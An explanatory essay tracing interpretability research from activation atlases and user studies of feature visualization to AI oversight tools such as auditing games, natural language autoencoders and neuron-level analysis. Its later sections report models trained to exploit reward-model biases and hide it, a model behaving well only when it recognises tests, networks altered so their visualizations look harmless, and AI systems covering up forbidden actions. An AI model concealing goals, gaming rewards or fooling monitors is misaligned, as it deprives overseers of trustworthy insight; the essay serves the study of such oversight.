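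In a middle layer, the atlas shows animal heads in one corner, with fur below them, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which turns into beaches and open water. Another region shows people, although very few of the 1,000 classes are about people. Its cells support classes such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". The people in the pictures have uniform skin color, which the team suspects reflects the training photographs. In his post announcing the atlas, Carter (2019) points out that sand and water are separate in this layer, where both support "sandbar", but appear fused in the last layer.

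### Fireboats, baseballs and noodles

An atlas can also show how the network arrives at a particular class. Carter and colleagues faded out every cell in a middle layer that did not support "fireboat", which left mostly windows, cranes and water. The window cells supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". The network apparently tells the two apart partly by the background, which is water for fireboats and buildings for streetcars. The team says it picked these cells for brevity, and it did not test this explanation by changing an image.

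One display in "Activation Atlas" places cells from left to right according to which of two classes they favor. In the comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", a cell on the scuba side strongly supported "steam locomotive". "So we tested it," Carter told The Verge. Adding a picture of a locomotive made the network label a snorkeler as a scuba diver. The network seems to use the same detector for the curved metal of locomotives and air tanks.

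In the comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", a cell on the shark side looked like a baseball. The detector seemed to respond both to red stitching and to white teeth in a pink mouth. When the team pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark", and a bigger baseball changed it to "baseball".

Schubert then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the class it was meant to disguise. They changed the network's answer to the intended class about two times in five, and about half the time when he could use the best corner of each image and the most effective size. He also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it wasn't just covering up the evidence for the right answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, a patch of noodles made the network mistake a frying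 pan for a wok 45% of the time, and some other patches succeeded up to 93% of the time.

These tests are the best evidence in either article that people can learn something true about a network from such pictures. People looked at the pictures, made a prediction and checked it, whereas the labels for memory cells in Carter's handwriting article came from looking alone. But Carter and colleagues say that not every comparison led to a working patch, and they don't report how many guesses failed. A patch showing an unrelated object would have been a stricter control than noise. Carter and colleagues concede that patches designed by computer fool networks far more reliably, and that another method would probably be better for finding such weaknesses systematically. The atlas did, however, reveal weaknesses they had not known to look for.

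The examples also show how much depends on the reader's judgment. Carter told The Verge that the network had grouped deep-water animals such as turtles with scuba divers and birds with snorkelers, which he called "sort of like a deeper understanding of the world". OpenAI's post presents noodles as a warning, because they appear with woks but aren't part of what makes something a wok. Yet in both cases the network had learned which things appear together in photographs, and the atlas doesn't show which of these associations are sensible.

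An atlas leaves out any combination of neurons that no image in the sample triggers. Carter and colleagues used a million activations but often found 100,000 sufficient. If a cell is too large, averaging can hide an important feature, and changing the UMAP settings changes the map. Researchers also can't line up the atlases of two layers or two models, because similar features land in unrelated places. For this reason the team called the atlas inadequate for helping researchers improve a model step by step. They also hoped, in the spirit of the 2017 essay, for a palette that would let an artist paint with "tree" instead of green.

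### Whether the pictures help people

Olah and colleagues also had doubts about the building blocks. A semantic dictionary relies on a neuron meaning roughly the same thing in every image, but they had found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, such as cats and cars. They suggested showing several varied pictures for such a neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who later worked with Carter and Olah on the same network, now blames many such cases partly on weak tools.

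The team also worried about attribution, because other researchers had shown many of its methods to be unreliable. Gradients give misleading attributions when neurons interact. For example, if a score is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, the score is 6, but multiplying each activation by its gradient credits each neuron with 6, for a total of 12. The team thought attribution between neighboring layers was safe because the connection there is essentially linear, and in their experience it was also reasonably reliable over longer distances near the output. They wrote that a trustworthy interface should not lead its users to wrong conclusions, but they did not run any tests with users.

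Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well feature visualizations help people predict what excites a channel, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used the same network and visualization method. Participants saw pictures that strongly excited one channel and pictures that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The ten people in the main experiment got 82% right with feature visualizations, compared with 50% expected from guessing, so the visualizations do carry information. With ordinary photographs that strongly excited the channel, they got 92% right and answered faster.

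A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Participants also did not do significantly better on channels hand-picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, which counts against the suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative. The photographs had an advantage because the test itself used photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want explanations of how a network handles real images.

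Feature visualization was also supposed to help people identify what causes a neuron to respond. Dog eyes nearly always come with dog faces, so photographs can't show which of the two excites a neuron, while an artificial picture should contain only what matters. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 crowdworkers. Each trial showed two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and participants chose the copy that would excite the channel more. They scored about 67% with feature visualizations, 66 to 67% with photographs or other aids, and 60% with no reference pictures. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better. A simple rule, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, scored 63%. One group saw photographs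 and feature visualizations together, as Olah and his co-authors recommend, and did no better than the rest.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the first experiment to nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs were more helpful than feature visualizations in every network where they compared the two. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. For two of the networks, they also made the task slightly harder by choosing test photographs with somewhat less extreme activations. Scores with feature visualizations fell almost to chance, and scores with photographs also dropped sharply. People had apparently learned what activates a channel most, but not much about how it behaves at other times.

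All three studies tested pictures of single channels. No participant used a semantic dictionary with attribution or an atlas, or could test a guess on the network. The studies therefore found a weakness in the pictures from which Carter and his colleagues built their interfaces, but did not measure how well people do with the interfaces themselves.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) question feature visualizations in a different way. They altered a copy of GoogLeNet so that its feature visualizations showed arbitrary images, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also tested the unaltered network, reasoning that if a visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in each layer as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers,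 the activations from visualizations were no more similar to those from photographs of the same class than activations from photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity increased only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on the method. A feature visualization finds the input that activates a neuron most, but you can infer little about a function's other values from its maximum. Between 0 and 1, the functions x and x²⁰ have the same minimum and maximum, yet at 0.9 the first equals 0.9 and the second about 0.12. The proof shows that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the minimum and maximum can guarantee a better prediction than guessing halfway between them. That result concerns the worst case, whereas the participants who scored 82% were predicting real neurons between extremes, and the pictures did help with those.

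Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualizations useful, but recommend them for exploring a network, not for confirming a hypothesis about it. Carter's team used the baseball as a hint, which they then checked with a patch. A regulator who receives a model from its developer has less reason to rely on the pictures, because the developer could have altered the network to make them look harmless.

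## From the interfaces to AI oversight (2019 to 2026)

By 2019 Chris Olah was leading an interpretability group at OpenAI called the Clarity team, which hoped to make such tools reliable enough for overseeing AI systems. The fullest account of its aims is Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), which set out Olah's views as Hubinger understood them after long discussions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) Olah called the account pretty accurate, but he gave much of the credit to a wider circle around Distill and noted that not everyone in it shared his views on safety. Carter belonged to that circle, but neither Hubinger nor Olah reported what Carter thought about safety.

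### Auditing, feedback and microscopes

Olah ranked auditing first among the uses of interpretability. Before releasing a model, its developer would inspect what it had learned and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. Carter and his colleagues had found the baseball weakness by chance while browsing an atlas, but an auditor can't rely on chance. The Clarity team therefore practiced with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for instance so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and must use interpretability tools to work out the change, without looking at the pictures the network gets wrong.

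The game has a known answer, so researchers can tell when an audit fails, but Hubinger reports no scores. He also considers auditing promising only for models that are not actively deceiving the tools, which excludes the most dangerous case.

A second use was feedback during training. Developers already train models on people's ratings of their answers, but such ratings can't catch a bad reason that happens to produce good answers. Olah and his co-authors had proposed in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that people also rate how a model reached its decision, as an interface displays it. A rater might, for example, mark down a network for recognizing fireboats by the water around them. If A is the rating of the answer and P the rating of the displayed process, training would then maximize

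A + λP

where λ sets how much the process counts. Training can raise P by improving the reasoning. It can also leave the reasoning alone and change how it looks in the display, and the formula rewards both equally. Olah and his co-authors had warned that this could end with "the model fooling us". The display would also lose much of its value for auditing, because the model would have trained against it. Hubinger thought it might help to compare successive versions of a model, which the Clarity team called model diffing, so that an overseer could follow what training was changing. But that comparison needs trustworthy tools too.

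Microscope AI is the use closest to Carter's own work. People would train a model to predict a large body of data, look inside it to find out what it had learned, and decide for themselves what to do. Olah said that Carter and Nielsen's thinking had deeply influenced the idea, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the name. Hubinger contrasts Google Translate, which people use for its translations, with an imagined interface to everything the program has implicitly learned about language. In the terms of the 2017 essay, Google Translate outsources a task, while the imagined interface could change how people think about language. Olah argued that a model used this way would also be safer because it would take no actions in the world.

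Using AI as a microscope would be slower than using agents, though, because an agent, a system that acts on its own, doesn't have to wait for people to understand what it has learned. Olah mostly agreed that agents would win, and he put more of his hopes on the other uses. In Hubinger's account, microscopes might still be adopted if machine learning researchers came to value understanding over benchmark scores, or if the leading group of AI developers were far enough ahead to accept a slower method. The study in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero is probably the closest anyone has come to a working microscope. AlphaZero had trained to win games, so even a system that learned by acting can serve as a microscope afterwards, although any dangers of training it remain.

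All of this assumes that people can still understand more powerful models. Olah expected the simplest models to be clear and somewhat larger ones to be muddled, because they lack the capacity for proper concepts. Better models would become clearer again up to about human level, and beyond that their concepts would be crisp but increasingly alien. He found InceptionV1 easier to understand than the older AlexNet, which fits part of this pattern. But the newer image networks that Zimmermann and colleagues tested in 2023 were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which counts against a steady trend toward clearer models.

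### Carter's later papers

Carter kept working with this group, co-authoring *Zoom In* (2020) and *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) with Olah, Cammarata and others. Cammarata now disputes the central evidence in *Zoom In*. Both papers appeared in Distill. Its editors put the journal on hiatus in July 2021 because they had come to doubt that it served authors better than self-publishing, and because the volunteers who ran it were burning out. Anthropic's interpretability team now publishes interactive articles on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

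At Anthropic, Carter was one of many co-authors on Ameisen and colleagues' 2025 paper, so it is weak evidence of what he himself contributed. Their method breaks activations into features, which are patterns that each seem to represent one concept, and then draws a graph of which features influence which others.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presents this as the beginnings of an "AI microscope". In one example, the company's model, Claude, completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A pattern for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line. When the researchers subtracted that pattern, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead, so the pattern affected what it wrote.

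People needed a few hours to read such a graph, even for prompts of only tens of words, and the graph captured only a fraction of the computation. If three hours covered 50 words and the work grew in proportion, 5,000 words of reasoning would take 300 hours. A clearer layout could shorten this, but hardly enough for people to check a model's everyday work, so several newer methods give part of the reading to another AI system.

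### Text in place of pictures

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call them "a convenient interface for interpretability" in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Carter is not a co-author, and the 2018 article he worked on took the opposite approach, keeping pictures because words would lose too much.

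An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations at one point in a text, a long list of numbers h, and writes a short description of them. The second sees only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. If its attempt is ĥ, training makes

‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible on average. A description that omits something important leads to a worse reconstruction, so the two copies can improve without anybody supplying correct descriptions, which nobody has.

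The researchers scored reconstruction on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Their NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8, so descriptions of at most a few hundred words carried most of the variation in the activations. Part of the 20 to 40% that was lost may be due to mistakes by the second copy of the model.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. False statements were a bigger problem. A description of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt, and such errors did not become less common with training. Broad themes were right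 more often than details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes and confirm what they find by other means.

Users can also edit the descriptions. In one experiment, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the couplet's ending then matched the edit, mostly with "mouse" or "house". Carter and Nielsen's font tool uses the same arithmetic, but there the user defines the change by collecting examples instead of rewriting a sentence.

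The most valuable finding for oversight is that the descriptions can point to suspicions a model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would do damage while coding. In 16% of cases, the descriptions suggested that the model had recognized it was being tested, although its written output never mentioned this. For real conversations, the figure was under 1%. Nobody can check an unwritten suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the test prompts more realistic. The rate fell or stayed level, as it should if it tracks real suspicion. However, it is a poor guide to how often the model suspects a test. In one case it was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected it was being tested, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 points in each response.

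### A hidden objective

The auditing game returned in 2025 with a language model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues trained a goal into a model, and other researchers who did not know the goal practiced trying to find it. Marks and colleagues first trained the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The documents claimed that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and answers lower when they tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

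The model was reluctant to reveal this when asked, but Anthropic reported that interpretability methods had found features for appeasing the biases. However, one common method, the sparse autoencoder (a second model trained to break activations into features), had helped automated auditors only when it had itself been trained on the invented documents, so it might have been working like a search engine for incriminating text.

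In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran the game again with tools trained only on general text. The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to show that the target knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon, so pointing out the chocolate was not enough. Agents without access to the target's training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

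That is a clear improvement, but an auditor that misses the objective in more than five out of six runs can't certify a model as safe. The tool also had to read the right layer, since an NLA that read a later one did not mention reward models. When agents could search the pretraining documents, ordinary search worked well and the NLA added nothing. The result is also weak evidence about human understanding, because one model investigated a second and a third graded the report. Two of the researchers had, however, calibrated the grader by hand.

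### Whether the neurons were readable all along

NLAs and sparse autoencoders both put a second model between the reader and the network. Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that this second model may be unnecessary. Researchers had turned to such tools because many neurons seemed polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. *Zoom In*, which Carter co-wrote, had introduced the idea through a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata helped find that circuit and now thinks he and his colleagues misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car from the combination. The well-known neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to a summary of his essay in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word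 post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

He retrained InceptionV1 with improvements from later network designs, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret in the original, but 99 to 100% were in the new version. This supports Olah's hope that better networks would be clearer, though the gain came from design rather than size. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job in each direction of their activation, positive or negative. Apparent exceptions are often extensions of an older job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

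The follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaced much of the human inspection with AI agents that run experiments and write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model was 95% accurate at telling text that activates a neuron from random text, though this is an easy contrast because random text seldom touches on a neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

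They also silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model's specialized sections, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. That suggests a reader can ignore most of the network at any moment. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models, allowing the same rise in error, and its results are less encouraging. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of one) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. These counts don't measure whether any one neuron is readable. Even if Cammarata is right about that, people would still have far too much to read.

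Other researchers had already been returning to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models, though neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

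The critics mostly object to the size of the claim. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure could be right even if most neurons had been described individually, because describing a part doesn't explain how thousands of parts together produce a decision.

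### The turn to near-term safety work

Two of the largest interpretability teams have stopped treating complete understanding as their main goal. In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced that their group at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering networks to problems whose solution would directly help make AGI safe. They were disappointed with their own and others' progress on reverse-engineering. They wrote that most existing techniques struggle with the behavior that now matters, such as long chains of reasoning and the actions of agents.

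Their leading example came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misbehavior on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This required neither a deep understanding of the model nor an elaborate display.

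The DeepMind team also decided that researchers easily fool themselves, and that every insight should be tested on a task with a measurable result. Geirhos and colleagues had similarly advised against using feature visualizations to confirm a hypothesis. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical effects of their theories. Nanda and colleagues allow open-ended exploration, but aim to spend two weeks on it before looking for a task that could test the result.

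Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly focused on a long-term plan to understand networks fully, and that it now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team wants monitors that read activations directly.

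This work still uses interactive displays. In May 2026 Anthropic's researchers released HeadVis, a tool for visualizing attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between words. Lindsey's other reasons include real incidents, such as AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on real people and trying to cover up forbidden actions. The team now investigates why a model acted as it did in such cases and has to explain the causes in terms the public can follow.
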